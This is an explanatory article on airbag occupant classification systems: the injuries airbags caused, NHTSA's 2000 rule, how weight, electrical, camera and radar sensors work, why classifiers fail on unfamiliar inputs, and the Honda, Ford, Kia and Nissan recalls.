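# Occupant classification for airbags and the problem of unfamiliar inputs

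## What occupant classification decides and why both errors can injure

An occupant classification system uses sensors and software in a car to assign the front passenger seat to a class, such as empty, child restraint (any infant carrier, child seat or booster), child or adult. The class determines whether the airbag status is ON, which means the passenger airbag may fire in a crash, or OFF, which means it stays folded in the dashboard. Engineers call keeping the airbag from firing suppression. American carmakers began to fit these systems widely in the 2000s, after airbags had killed more than a hundred children.

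Every such system works from an estimate that can be wrong in either direction. An airbag left on in front of an infant can kill the infant in a crash that would otherwise have hurt nobody, while an adult whose airbag is off loses protection they may need in a severe crash.

### How the same bag saves one person and kills another

When a crash sensor detects a hard enough deceleration, the airbag control unit ignites a propellant, and the gas from it fills the bag. According to a Clemson University guide to automotive electronics, the bag deploys fully about 0.05 seconds after detection, moving at about 200 mph (320 km/h). The passenger bag holds about 140 liters, compared with about 60 for the driver's, because it has a wider gap to fill.

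The crash severity at which a front airbag fires depends on whether the occupant is wearing a seat belt. According to Mueller's *Airbags*, an overview for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US crash-research body, the airbag typically fires for an unbelted occupant in a crash equivalent to hitting a rigid wall at 10 to 12 mph (16 to 19 km/h). For a belted occupant the threshold is about 16 mph (26 km/h), because the belt alone usually gives enough protection at lower speeds.

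In a typical 48 km/h (30 mph) crash into a barrier, the control unit has about 15 to 20 milliseconds to decide whether to fire the airbag. The bag breaks through its cover at about 25 milliseconds and is mostly full just after 50. By then, a belted adult who was sitting back in the seat has moved only about 12 centimeters toward the dashboard. The violent part of the inflation is over before the adult reaches the bag, so the face and chest meet a cushion that has almost stopped moving. The belt and bag then bring the body to rest over roughly the next 50 milliseconds.

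Someone already at the dashboard meets the bag much earlier, while its force is greatest. *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection* (2000), from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes two ways this can injure them. In the "punch-out" effect, the cover hits the person as the bag bursts out of its housing. In the "membrane" effect, the unfolding bag first wraps around the person's contours and then snaps toward its full shape, taking the head with it.

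A rear-facing infant seat puts a baby in this place. The shell stands between the baby and the dashboard, with the head a short distance from the airbag cover, and the bag drives the shell into the back of the head. NHTSA's *Counts of Frontal Air Bag Related Fatalities and Seriously Injured Persons* (2009) lists the infants individually. One of them, a five-month-old girl in California, died of skull fractures and brain injury in September 1995 in a crash that changed the car's speed by less than 10 mph. The belts were in use and she was properly secured in her seat. Investigators attributed her injuries to the airbag's cover flap, the bag itself and the back of the child seat. Low speed was normal in these cases. *Air Bag Induced Injury Mechanisms for Infants in Rear Facing Child Restraints* (1997) examined five, and four were crashes with a severity under 15 mph.

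Older children mostly reached the dashboard because hard braking just before the crash slid them forward. All but a few of those NHTSA had counted by 2000 were riding without any restraint. Adults can end up there too, by falling asleep against the dashboard or leaning over it. Engineers call an occupant "out of position" if the way they are sitting means a firing airbag could injure them.

NHTSA stated explicitly that what the victims had in common was being very close to an airbag when it started to inflate, not their height, weight, sex or age. A system that sorts people into children and adults is therefore using the size and type of occupant as a stand-in for distance. This usually works, but it fails for an adult whose head is on the dashboard, however well the system recognizes adults.

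### The deaths of the 1990s and the rule of 2000

NHTSA confirmed the first death of a child from an airbag in 1993. Passenger airbags were then quickly becoming common in American vehicles, but their early record was poor. According to a 1996 NHTSA tally, they had saved an estimated 164 front passengers and killed 32, nine of them infants in rear-facing seats.

By 1 April 2000 the agency's crash investigators had confirmed 158 deaths from airbags, including 92 children, 18 of whom had been in rear-facing seats. Later investigations raised the number of children killed in crashes between 1993 and 1999 to 123. The final count, which runs to 1 January 2009, is 296 deaths, including 191 children, 29 of whom were in rear-facing seats. The driver's airbag killed eight of the 191. Investigators examined each of these deaths individually, whereas the numbers of lives saved are statistical estimates.

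As quick first steps, the agency required new warning labels in cars, allowed owners to apply for a manual on-off switch, and in March 1997 changed its crash test so that manufacturers could fit less powerful airbags. A 1998 act of Congress ordered it to write a rule that would improve protection for occupants of different sizes while reducing the danger from the airbag.

That rule appeared on 12 May 2000. For the passenger side, manufacturers could either detect a young child and suppress the airbag or use low-risk deployment, which means firing the bag in a way designed not to injure a child or a person close to it. They could also combine the approaches, and the rule allowed for a system that tracks an occupant's position and suppresses the bag when someone comes too close. The rule therefore didn't require classification, but it made classification one of the main ways to comply. US and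 European test procedures now check classification with dummies and child seats.

The requirements were to apply to a growing share of new cars between 1 September 2003 and 31 August 2006. According to *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection* (Federal Register, 2003), NHTSA cut the first year's share from 35 to 20 percent, partly because two suppliers had dropped their plans to offer devices that suppress the airbag for a child. All light vehicles had to comply by 1 September 2007, according to NHTSA's 2010 history, *Special Crash Investigations*.

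The deaths then nearly stopped. By the end of 2008 the investigators had confirmed no child killed by an airbag in a car of model year 2004 or later. Most of the decline came too early for classifiers to have caused it. Parents had moved their children to the back seat, and airbags had become weaker. The same history reports that in crash data from three states, the share of infants and toddlers riding in front fell from 26 percent in 1995 to 8 percent in 2001. Airbag deaths in that age group fell by about two-thirds over the same years, before any car had to meet the new rule. *Pediatric motor vehicle crashes injuries*, a systematic review of work from 1970 to 2023, also attributes the drop in reports of head and neck injuries from airbags to seating children in the back.

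Mueller describes serious injuries from properly functioning airbags as rare today. That is surely right, but the number is low partly because small children seldom sit in the seat a classifier monitors, so it doesn't measure how well the classifier performs when one does. NHTSA stopped publishing routine counts in 2010.

### Why the class has to be ready before the crash

A control unit that has 20 milliseconds to judge a crash has no time to work out who is on the seat, and it can't safely delay the airbag to do so. In the computer simulations of *Preliminary injury risk estimation for occupants involved in frontal crashes*, firing the airbag 2, 10 or 20 milliseconds into the crash made little difference to a belted occupant. Beyond 20 milliseconds, the measures of head and chest injury rose markedly, with those for the head rising most. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards;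 Occupant Crash Protection* (2001), which answers petitions against the rule, explains that a late airbag leaves even a belted occupant time to move up against the dashboard, where the bag then inflates in their face.

Classification is too slow to run during a crash. Farmer and Jain (2003), in *Occupant Classification System for Automotive Airbag Suppression*, described a system that used a single grayscale camera to assign the seat to one of four classes (rear-facing infant seat, child, adult, empty). They called it real-time because it took less than five seconds, which is fast enough for a passenger who has just sat down but about 250 times too slow for a crash. The system therefore classifies the seat during normal use of the car and stores the airbag status, which the control unit reads when a crash occurs.

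A stored occupant status can go out of date. *Airbag-Related Ocular and Facial Trauma in Unrestrained Pediatric Front-Seat Passengers* (Singh, Barwa and colleagues, 2026) describes two siblings, aged six and nine, whose father braked sharply at 10 to 20 km/h to avoid an obstruction. Both front airbags of the 2020 car deployed, although it had hit nothing, and the passenger airbag injured both children's faces and eyes. The girl also had fractures of the nose and eye socket. Moments earlier, the younger child had climbed from the back to share the front seat, and neither child was wearing a belt. The doctors suspected a malfunction, but no engineer investigated it, and they do not report whether the car classified its occupants. Still, the case shows how soon an airbag may deploy after the seat's occupants change. A system that needs several seconds to update its classification could still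 have been using the old one.

### Which errors do harm

A wrong class matters if it leads to the wrong airbag status. The table is for a car that sets the airbag ON for an adult and OFF for everything else. Its last row shows what happens when an adult is out of position, which is not a separate class.

| On the seat | Labeled empty (OFF) | Labeled child restraint (OFF) | Labeled child (OFF) | Labeled adult (ON) |
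|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Correct | No harm | No harm | Bag fires at an empty seat; repair cost |
| Infant in rear-facing restraint | No harm | Correct | No harm | Can kill, even in a minor crash |
| Child without restraint | No harm from the error | No harm from the error | Correct | Can kill, especially after hard braking |
| Adult sitting back | Airbag protection lost | Airbag protection lost | Airbag protection lost | Correct |
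| Adult leaning on dashboard | Bag cannot strike; no cushion either | Bag cannot strike; no cushion either | Bag cannot strike; no cushion either | Class correct, but the bag can kill |

The first four rows contain twelve possible errors. Six change nothing, because the wrong class and the right class both set the airbag to OFF. One wastes an airbag, three leave an adult without an airbag, and two expose a child to one.

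These harms depend on the airbag policy as much as on the classifier. An engineer might leave the airbag ON for empty seats because there is nobody to hurt. Labeling an infant carrier as an empty seat could then kill the infant in a crash, whereas the same mistake would not expose the infant to the airbag if the policy suppressed it for empty seats. Low-risk deployment also changes the outcomes, since a child labeled as an adult would be hit by a gentler airbag if the car deployed it that way for everyone.

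Accuracy, the share of seats classified correctly, does not reflect how much harm each error does. Suppose two classifiers are each tested on 1,000 seats. The first makes 50 errors, all of them labeling an occupied child seat as empty. Its accuracy is 95 percent, and it exposes no child to the airbag. The second makes only 10 errors, for an accuracy of 99 percent, but each error labels an infant carrier as an adult. A buyer who compared only accuracy would choose the second classifier, which is more dangerous. Measuring safety requires multiplying the frequency of each combination in the table by the harm it causes, then adding the results. Farmer and Jain reported an accuracy of about 95 percent on more than 21,000 images, which means roughly a thousand errors. That accuracy figure does not show how many of those errors, if any, would put a live airbag in front of a child.

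Keeping the airbag OFF whenever possible would put adults at greater risk. NHTSA estimates, according to Mueller, that in frontal crashes a belt alone reduces the risk of death by 50 percent, an airbag alone by 34 percent, and the two together by 61 percent. Of every 100 people who would die with neither, 50 would die with only a belt and 39 with both. A wrong OFF therefore raises a belted adult's risk of dying in such a crash by a little over a quarter. Among unbelted adults, the number of deaths rises from 66 to 100, an increase of about half.

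Adults also occupy the front seat far more often than infants do, so a small extra risk to each adult adds up. According to NHTSA, front airbags had saved an estimated 5,117 front passengers by the start of 2009, 2,883 of them unbelted. The agency's confirmed count of deaths caused by passenger airbags is 183 children and 13 adult passengers. Leaving every passenger airbag permanently OFF would have spared those 196 people, but about five thousand others would have died.

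A wrong OFF does harm only in a crash severe enough for the airbag to have made the difference, whereas a wrong ON in front of a rear-facing seat turns a city-speed collision that the baby would probably have survived unhurt into a fatal one. Deciding when to fire on a doubtful classification involves weighing these unequal harms.

### When the cabin differs from the training examples

A classifier of this sort learns from sensor readings or images, each labeled with the correct class. Its training distribution is the range of situations these examples came from, including how often each situation occurs. If *x* is what the sensors record and *y* is the true class, the examples are draws from a distribution P(*x*, *y*). A test on further draws measures accuracy on that distribution and does not guarantee the same accuracy on any other.

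Farmer and Jain's images are an example of such a range. They came from eight vehicles over four months, in moderate light, with a wide variety of passengers. A classifier trained on a collection like this would have many varied examples to learn from, but none from other vehicles and few or none from a cabin at night.

An out-of-distribution, or unfamiliar, input is one unlike those in the training distribution. Suppose every infant carrier in the training examples was uncovered, and a parent then straps in a carrier with a thick blanket over it, as parents do every winter. The blanket hides the baby and the outline of the shell, so the camera image resembles no training example. The carrier is out of distribution for this classifier, but might not be for one trained on covered carriers.

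A training distribution has no sharp boundary, because it includes frequencies. If three images out of 21,000 show a blanket, the classifier has seen covered carriers but has had very little from which to learn them. An unfamiliar input also doesn't always lead to a wrong class, and a wrong class doesn't always cause harm. The system may still correctly label the covered carrier as a child restraint, or it may label it as an empty seat, which is wrong but keeps the airbag OFF. The danger lies in the one remaining column of the table, and nobody has measured how often unfamiliar inputs fall there.

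The covered carrier belongs to one of the system's existing classes, and only its appearance is new. The same is true of a child seat model released after the car. The correct class for both is child restraint, and the classifier could learn to assign it given enough examples of the new appearance.

A classifier whose four classes are empty seat, child restraint, child and adult has no correct class for a large dog, a cardboard box with a belt around it, or two children sharing one seat, like the siblings in Singh and colleagues' report. It will still return one of the four, because it has no other output. There can still be a correct airbag status. For two children it is OFF, but a system that relies on weight might well set it ON, since a six-year-old and a nine-year-old together can weigh about as much as a small woman. More examples of dogs will not help unless the designers also add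 a class for dogs or let the system decline to answer.

Some inputs are hard to classify even though they are familiar. A tall twelve-year-old can be nearly the same height and weight as a 5th-percentile adult, a small woman of the minimum size for which the airbag is normally expected to be ON. The training examples may include hundreds of each, but the classifier is uncertain because the two classes overlap in what the sensors can measure. A component that detects novelty would not flag these inputs. Collecting more of the same data would not separate the classes, though a sensor that measures something else might. The uncertainty matters because the airbag should be OFF for the child and ON for the adult. Uncertainty between a child restraint and an unrestrained child would not matter, since both lead to OFF.

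## How sensors and software turn a seat into a class

Sensors measure force, electrical resistance, light or a radio echo, and software infers the occupant's class, such as child or adult, from those measurements. If two occupants produce the same measurements, the software assigns them the same class, however different they look. Better software cannot change this, so the choice of sensor determines some of the errors in advance.

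### Weighing the passenger

The oldest systems weigh whatever is on the seat. Early designs had strain gauges in the seat structure and switched off or modified the airbag below a threshold of typically 25 to 30 kg, according to *Machine Learning for In-Vehicle Occupant Classification* (Daboul and Kassem, 2025), a master's thesis from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden with data from Volvo Cars.

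A strain gauge is a strip of metal foil on a steel part that carries the seat. When somebody sits down, the steel bends very slightly and stretches the foil, and the foil's electrical resistance *R* rises:

Δ*R* / *R* = *k* × *ε*

Here *ε* is the relative stretch and *k* is a constant, usually about 2 for metal foil. A stretch of one part in a thousand raises the resistance by only 0.2 percent, so a circuit has to amplify the signal before a control unit can use it. Because the gauges also carry the seat's weight, the control unit stores the reading for an empty seat and subtracts it from every later one. This zero has to be set again when the unit is replaced, so Nissan's dealer bulletin *Voluntary Safety Recall Campaign Occupant Classification System Control Unit Replacement* (2016) includes a "zero point reset".

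With gauges at all four corners of the seat, software can add the forces to get a weight and compare them to find the center of gravity. Some cars have fewer gauges. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2017), the closing report of a defect investigation, describes a Nissan system with two load sensors, both on the seat rail nearer the middle of the car. Suppose the rails are 40 cm apart and a passenger puts 50 kg on the seat. The inner rail carries 25 kg when the passenger sits in the middle, but only 18.75 kg after a shift of 5 cm toward the door. A centered passenger who puts 37.5 kg on the seat produces the same reading, so software that receives data only from the inner rail cannot distinguish the two passengers.

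Even a perfectly accurate weight measurement cannot distinguish a tightly belted child seat from a small adult. An infant and carrier might weigh 15 kg together. If the belt presses down with 150 newtons on each side, it adds the equivalent of about 30 kg, and the cushion carries about 45 kg. The dummy that represents a 5th-percentile adult weighs 49 kg, and a real woman of that size puts less than her full weight on the cushion because her feet rest on the floor. Gauges under the seat register the belt's full pull only if the belt is attached to the car's body. If it is attached to the seat frame above the gauges, its downward pull on the cushion and upward pull on the frame cancel out. Some designs add a belt tension sensor, because few adults would tolerate a belt that tight.

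A bladder system weighs the passenger with a flat, fluid-filled bag under the seat cushion, connected by a tube to a pressure sensor. Pressure is force divided by area, so the reading depends on how the foam spreads the load as well as on the load's weight. The seat maker has to calibrate each finished seat, a step that appears in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V201* (2026), a recall filing by Ford. The sensor produces a single number, which can't be used to tell where on the cushion the load sits. The reading also includes belt tension, wherever the belt attaches, because the belt squeezes the cushion.

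A pressure mat recovers some of the shape of the load with a grid of small cells whose resistance falls under pressure. The control unit reads the cells one after another to build a coarse map. Software can use the map to compute the total load, the contact area, the highest pressure and the distance between the two peaks that a person's sit bones make. The base of a child seat tends to leave straight edges or ridges instead. But a mat measures nothing above the cushion, so it can't locate the passenger's head or tell whether a child seat faces forward or backward if both versions have the same base.

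### Measuring the body's electrical properties

Some cars classify occupants by electrical conductivity instead of weight, because a living body conducts electricity and a plastic child seat hardly does. An electrode in the cushion carries a weak alternating signal, and a person sitting directly on the cushion changes the current. A child in a restraint changes the current much less, because the child sits several centimeters higher, with plastic and padding in between.

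BMW's manual for the X3 M, under *Automatic deactivation of the front passenger airbags* (2021), describes a system that measures the resistance of the human body. The system turns the airbags off both for an empty seat and for a child in a restraint, so it does not need to distinguish between the two. But it depends on good electrical contact with the passenger, and BMW asks owners to keep the seat dry, avoid unapproved covers and cushions, and keep electronic devices off the seat when a child restraint is on it. Electrical sensing cannot measure the passenger's weight or distance from the dashboard.

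### Cameras

A camera mounted near the mirror records the outline of a child seat, the passenger's face and the position of the shoulders. An ordinary camera works poorly at night because it gets very little light. Infrared cameras have their own lamps, which shine at wavelengths the driver cannot see, but direct sunlight can still overpower them.

Depth cameras add distance. A time-of-flight camera sends out infrared light and works out from its delay *t* how far away each point is:

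*d* = *c* × *t* / 2

where *c* is the speed of light. One centimeter of distance changes the delay by only 67 trillionths of a second, so most such cameras measure a shift in the rhythm of pulsing light instead of timing a single flash. Other designs compare the views from two lenses. Either way, the system can measure how far the head is from the dashboard, for which size and weight are only stand-ins.

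A camera cannot measure weight or see through obstacles, such as the shell that hides a child in a rear-facing seat. The supplier Aptiv nevertheless has a product that relies on a camera alone.

### Radar

Radio waves pass through cloth and most plastics and need no light. A cabin radar typically transmits a chirp, a signal whose frequency rises steadily, and compares each echo with what it is transmitting at that moment. An echo from distance *R* arrives late by 2*R*/*c*, and the outgoing frequency has meanwhile moved on. If the chirp sweeps a bandwidth *B* in a time *T*, the difference in frequency is

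*f* = (*B* / *T*) × (2*R* / *c*)

If the radar sweeps 4 GHz in 50 microseconds and the passenger is 75 cm away, the transmitted signal and its echo differ in frequency by 400 kHz. A Fourier transform separates the mixed echoes by frequency, and each frequency corresponds to one distance. Several antennas receive the same echo at slightly different times, which gives its direction. The result is a heatmap of distance against angle, where brighter cells mean stronger reflections.

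The 4 GHz sweep can separate surfaces about 4 cm apart in distance. Small arrays measure direction much less precisely. An array that resolves 15 degrees blurs together everything within about 20 cm at that range. Radar is very sensitive to motion and can detect the few millimeters a chest moves during breathing. It cannot measure the passenger's weight, and metal objects reflect strongly enough to hide weaker echoes.

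Earlier experiments that Daboul and Kassem review also suggest that radar is better at detecting occupants than at classifying them. Van Marter and colleagues fixed a 60 GHz radar to the ceiling of a five-seat car and recorded 657 trials with 15 adults, 11 children and a realistic baby doll. Their network correctly detected whether a seat was occupied 95.6 percent of the time, but it identified the correct class (adult, child or baby) only 88.7 percent of the time. A 77 GHz system detected infants and children left alone in a car with more than 95 percent accuracy, but distinguished adults from children with about 74 percent accuracy.

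### From an image to an airbag status

Farmer and Jain built their four-class camera system of 2003 for a digital signal processor, a chip cheap enough to fit in every car. Engineers of that period usually chose the features themselves. Features are the numbers a program computes from an image to choose a class, such as the area of the occupant's outline or the directions of its edges. Daboul and Kassem also describe a later system by Malneedi and Soman, which searched infrared images for the patterns of light and dark typical of a face, then passed the result to a classifier that separated adults from children. The system was right more than 99 percent of the time in controlled tests. Such a design is easy to understand, but a face detector has little information to use if the passenger's face is out of view.

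A neural network learns its features from labeled examples. In a typical current pipeline, the software first crops the camera image to a rectangle around one seat, so the driver's arm or a child in the back doesn't influence the classification. It then scales the crop to a fixed size and evens out the brightness.

The network then passes the crop through a series of layers. In the early layers, small filters slide across the image and respond to edges and textures, while later layers combine these responses into larger shapes. The last of these layers produces the feature vector, a list of a few hundred or a few thousand numbers. Training adjusts the filters until these numbers help separate the classes in the examples, and nobody assigns the numbers a meaning.

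A final layer multiplies the features by learned weights and adds them up to one score *s* for each class. The softmax function turns the scores into numbers between 0 and 1:

*p*ₖ = exp(*s*ₖ) / [exp(*s*₁) + exp(*s*₂) + … + exp(*s*_K)]

where *K* is the number of classes and *p*ₖ is the probability that the network gives to class *k*. Suppose the scores are 0.5 for empty, 3 for child restraint, 1 for child and 2 for adult. Softmax gives 5, 63, 9 and 23 percent, and the system picks child restraint. During training, the usual penalty for each example is −log *p* of the correct class, which is zero if the network gives that class 100 percent and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

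Softmax probabilities always add up to 100 percent, which leaves no probability for "none of these". They also depend only on the differences between scores. If all four scores in the example were 6.5 lower, at −6, −3.5, −5.5 and −4.5, the percentages would be the same. A network might produce such low scores because the image contains little of what it learned to associate with any class, and softmax would discard that information. The 63 percent figure therefore measures only how one class compares with the other three, assuming that one of the four is right.

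The system doesn't act on a single image. A common way to smooth the results is a running average:

*q*ₜ = *α* *p*ₜ + (1 − *α*) *q*ₜ₋₁

where *p*ₜ is the newest probability and *q* is the average. With *α* = 0.05, one bad frame can move the average by no more than five percentage points. The price is delay. If an adult gets out and a child climbs in, and the network recognizes the child perfectly from the first frame, a camera with ten frames a second still needs 1.4 seconds before the average for "adult" falls below one half. A cautious designer who wants it below 20 percent waits 3.2 seconds. Averaging removes errors that come and go. It does nothing about a blanket over an infant carrier, which looks much the same in every frame and can produce the same error a hundred times in a row.

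Finally, the software translates the class into an airbag status and sends it over the car's data network to the airbag control unit. The message usually includes a counter and a checksum, which let the control unit detect missing or damaged messages. In a simple design, the only information about the occupant is the class or the status, so the control unit cannot distinguish an "adult" result that the classifier scored at 51 percent from one it scored at 99 percent.

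### Radar and camera with 61 occupants

For the Chalmers thesis, Daboul and Kassem had recordings of 61 people in the front passenger seat of a parked Volvo: 11 adults, 38 children facing forward and 12 facing backward. The radar supplied heatmaps of 25 by 34 cells. An existing network had extracted keypoints from the camera images, which are the three-dimensional positions of the nose, shoulders, hips and other body parts.

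The researchers assigned classes by size and seating direction, with no class for an empty seat. A forward-facing person counted as an adult above 139.7 cm and 46.7 kg, and as a child up to 124.5 cm and 25.6 kg. This leaves a wide gap between the two classes, and the people in it, such as most ten-year-olds, would be the hardest to classify. The researchers also removed stretches of data in which a parent or engineer reached in through the open door.

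The thesis used an early radar classifier from Volvo Cars as a baseline. Its training data covered about a week and a half and lacked rear-facing children in particular. The classifier was right on 44 percent of 25,764 samples, and it recognized about 1 percent of the samples that showed a rear-facing child. Only 24 percent of the samples it labeled "adult" showed an adult, so it would have made the dangerous error of turning the airbag on for roughly 11,000 samples of children, more than half of the child samples in the test. Newer systems are better, according to the thesis, but the result shows how badly a classifier can fail when its training data has almost no examples of one kind of occupant.

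Their own design reads 32 heatmaps in a row. A convolutional network extracts features from each heatmap, and a second network with a memory (an LSTM) combines them over time. This replaces a fixed running average with a learned one. They split the data into five parts and tested on each in turn after training on the other four. They kept all recordings of each person in the same part so that the network couldn't score well by recognizing individuals.

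The best radar-only version was right 89.2 percent of the time. The thesis also gives each class an F1 score, which combines the share of that class the system finds with the share of its labels for that class that are correct, and has a maximum of 1. The score was 0.93 for forward-facing children, 0.84 for adults and 0.83 for rear-facing children. Adding the camera keypoints raised accuracy to 90.8 percent and the score for adults to 0.89, but the score for rear-facing children fell to 0.79. That drop is well within the variation between the five tests, so the keypoints may have made no difference to this class.

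The camera keypoints provided almost no useful information about rear-facing children, the occupants an airbag is most likely to kill, because the seat shell hides them from the camera. Their keypoints were so unreliable that the system often replaced them with zeros and a marker for missing data. Daboul and Kassem left these children out of the keypoint-only experiments. In a single test without rotation, a simple statistical model then distinguished adults from forward-facing children, an easier task, with F1 scores above 0.96.

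With only 12 rear-facing children and 11 adults, each of the five tests contained two or three people from each of these classes, so one unusual child could change the result substantially. The best radar network's average F1 score rose steadily with more training data, from 0.61 with 15 percent of the data to 0.87 with all of it. A much simpler method, a support vector machine using heatmaps averaged over time, reached 0.86 with all the data. This suggests that the number of people limited the results more than the network's design did. Accuracy could be quite different in a moving car or with an object on the seat.

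### A broken sensor and a sound one

A failed part can also cause a system to set the wrong airbag status, as in three 2026 recalls. In two of them, the airbag may deploy with a child in the seat, and in the third, it stays OFF for adults.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V332* (2026), filed by Honda, concerns a seat weight sensor. After a natural disaster hit a supplier's plant, the sensor's maker temporarily switched to a different circuit-board material without verifying it sufficiently. The new material can strain a capacitor, which may then crack and cause a short circuit when humidity gets in. Honda had received 228 warranty claims and no reports of injury. The recall extends one from February 2024, which covered over 815,000 vehicles in North America, according to the car news site Auto123. Honda had missed the additional cars partly because the supplier miscalculated when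 production of the bad parts ended.

In the Ford cars, the bladder system's hose can separate from its fitting and leak fluid. Ford knew of six cases. The Kia filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V545* (2026), describes a tube that the seat supplier had routed wrongly. Raising the seat to its highest position can pinch the tube, and repeated adjustment may damage it.

Nissan's *Defect Information Report* from 2016 covers an older recall, of cars with the system that has two load sensors on one rail. In contrast, nothing in these cars was broken, apart from a small number with the wrong replacement part. If an adult got in or sat in an unusual way, the software could classify the adult as a child or the seat as empty.

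| Recall | Vehicles | Estimated share with the defect | What went wrong | Effect on the airbag | Warning to the occupants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda, 2026 | 98,892 | 1% | Cracked capacitor, short circuit | May fire at a child | Fault lamp may light |
| Ford, 2026 | 3,170 | 1% | Broken bladder port, fluid leak | OFF for everyone | Fault lamp, text message and OFF light |
| Kia EV9, 2026 | 21,290 | 6% | Pinched and damaged bladder tube | May stay ON for a child restraint | Fault lamp may light, belt chime may sound |
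| Nissan, 2016 | 3,278,983 | 100% | Software misjudged unusual entry or posture | OFF for an adult | OFF light if classified as a child, none if classified as empty |

The column of percentages reflects the difference between the two kinds of failure. A bad part is in only some cars, and a mechanic can replace it. A gap in what the software can handle is in every car that runs that software, but it stays hidden until someone sits in a way that exposes it.

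A car's control unit runs a self-diagnosis to find broken parts, checking whether each voltage is within its normal range, whether the reading for an empty seat has drifted, and whether messages keep arriving. A bladder that has lost its fluid probably fails such a check immediately, which would explain why Ford's system turns the airbag OFF and lights the fault lamp. Adults then lose the airbag's protection, but the lamp alerts them to the fault.

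The Honda and Kia filings are less reassuring because both state only that the fault lamp "may" light. Self-diagnosis catches many broken parts, but it can miss a damaged sensor whose signal is wrong but still within the normal range. NHTSA also mentions a recall of 622,110 Nissan Sentras in which the belt buckle bracket could bend, causing the system to misclassify a child seat and leave the airbag on. An electrical check may miss a bent bracket because the damage leaves every circuit intact.

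Hardware tests cannot detect an unfamiliar input, because the sensor is working correctly. When a parent straps in a carrier under a blanket, the camera delivers a sharp image of a blanket, the voltages are normal, and every message arrives on time. The mistake happens afterwards, when the software assigns the image to a class, a step that hardware tests don't examine. A second identical camera wouldn't help either, because both would send the same picture to the same classifier.

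The Nissan investigation shows how hard such an error is to diagnose. A first recall in 2014 reprogrammed the software to handle vibration better while the car idled. Owners kept complaining that the OFF light came on with an adult in the seat, and most of the complaints alleged that dealers could not reproduce or correct the problem. This would be expected if the error depended on how somebody had sat down that day. Tests by NHTSA, Nissan and the supplier eventually found that even the reprogrammed system could misclassify adults, especially those of about 105 to 135 pounds (48 to 61 kg), depending on how they got in. Once the car was moving, the software kept the wrong class until the car had stood still for 12 to 13 seconds.

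Nissan's recall announcement, *Occupant Classification System*, distinguishes between two lamps. The red lamp reports a fault detected by the car's self-diagnosis. The yellow lamp shows that the passenger airbag is OFF, so an adult passenger who sees it lit can recognize an error that self-diagnosis cannot detect. In the original design, the yellow lamp lit if the software classified an adult as a child, but stayed dark if it classified the adult as an empty seat. Because the lamp was also dark when the airbag was ON, the adult could not see the second error. The 2016 remedy made the software classify more often and lit the yellow lamp for empty seats as well.

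## Which cabin contents and postures mislead the system

The Nissan recalls of 2014 and 2016 are the main field example of people sitting in ways that working sensors could not classify correctly. The company's engineers suspected early on that posture was a cause, but they took nearly three years and two recalls to deal with it.

### Nissan's two recalls

In February 2013 Nissan announced a recall for badly made strain gauges. Warranty claims then fell sharply, but some owners of repaired cars still reported trouble. Nissan visited two dealers, interviewed customers and had the supplier, Calsonic Kansei, take apart a component from a car in use. Nissan tentatively concluded that the gauges were unrelated to these complaints and that the passengers had probably been sitting in odd positions.

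Nissan also learned of a crash in which the passenger airbag had apparently failed to fire. The car's data recorder showed that the system had classified the seat as empty, which contradicted the accident report. Nissan and the supplier examined the parts and found no defect. Nissan learned of two similar cases that winter. It obtained four cars from the field, reproduced the problems customers had reported, and found that new software settings would fix all four.

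In its defect report of 24 March 2014, Nissan said the system could classify an adult's seat as empty if the engine vibrated strongly at idle while the person got in, or if the person sat unusually right afterward. Nissan blamed the sensitivity of the software's calibration. Vibration probably matters because it makes the load reading fluctuate, which can hide the change when a light person sits down. But engine vibration can't be the whole explanation, because the recall included about 29,000 LEAFs, which are electric.

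The 2014 recall covered 989,701 cars. Dealers reprogrammed the software to handle vibration at idle better and to reduce the chance that it would classify a seat as empty when someone was sitting in it in an unusual position. They had repaired 858,813 cars, or 87 percent, by the third quarter of 2015, according to Nissan's *Recall Quarterly Report* (2015).

Nissan's *Questions & Answers for the Occupant Classification System (OCS) Calibration* told owners to see a dealer if the yellow lamp was lit with an adult in the seat. That advice could not help with this error, in which the lamp stayed dark. The same document described a lit lamp above an empty seat as normal, which contradicted Nissan's defect report.

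NHTSA reopened the matter in March 2015, after about 124 complaints from owners whose cars dealers had already repaired. By August the agency and Nissan together had 1,271 complaints and field reports, according to NHTSA's *Occupant Classification System Failure* (2015). The closing report, NHTSA's *Occupant Classification System Failure* (2017), puts the count at 2,948 by the end of May 2016. It also lists 7,494 warranty claims, five crashes and three injuries, but no deaths.

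Nissan told the agency in June 2015 that the first recall had fixed the defect and that some warranty claims involved systems that were working properly. The disagreement was partly about two different errors. The 2014 recall addressed adults classified as an empty seat, whereas most of the later complaints were about a lit OFF lamp, which meant the software had classified the adult as a child. Passengers could not notice the empty-seat error before a crash, so the number of complaints is a very poor measure of how often it occurred.

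Tests then showed that the reprogrammed software could still misclassify adults, especially small ones, and Nissan announced the second recall in the spring of 2016. According to Nissan's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2016), it covered 3,278,983 cars at first and 3,296,947 by August, after Nissan added more Sentras. The new description of the defect named rare ways of getting into the car and unusual postures immediately afterwards, and no longer mentioned engine vibration.

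Nissan did not list these ways of getting in, but the position of the sensors suggests that sitting down near the door is one of them. Both load sensors are on the inner rail, away from the door. With the rails 40 cm apart, as before, a woman who puts 50 kg on the seat and first sits 10 cm toward the door loads the inner rail with only 12.5 kg, as much as a centered child of 25 kg would. If the driver pulls away at that moment, the software keeps the wrong class, and a stop at a stop sign is usually too short for the software to correct it.

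The Altima, Maxima, Murano, Rogue and Sentra got the second repair as new software, while the other models got a new control unit with further improvements. Nissan told dealers in a bulletin, *Occupant Classification System Voluntary Safety Recall Campaign* (2016), that it was confident the plan would resolve the issue, but it also extended the warranty on the system to 15 years with no mileage limit, to cover problems the recall might not fix. More frequent classification shortens the time that a wrong class lasts, and the new lamp logic makes the error visible. The longer warranty was still sensible, because both sensors remain on one rail, where a passenger near the door seems too light.

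### Other postures

The system in the 2007 and 2008 Kia Sorento could classify an incorrectly seated adult as a small adult or a child and switch the airbag off, according to a Transport Canada recall notice. Dealers updated the software.

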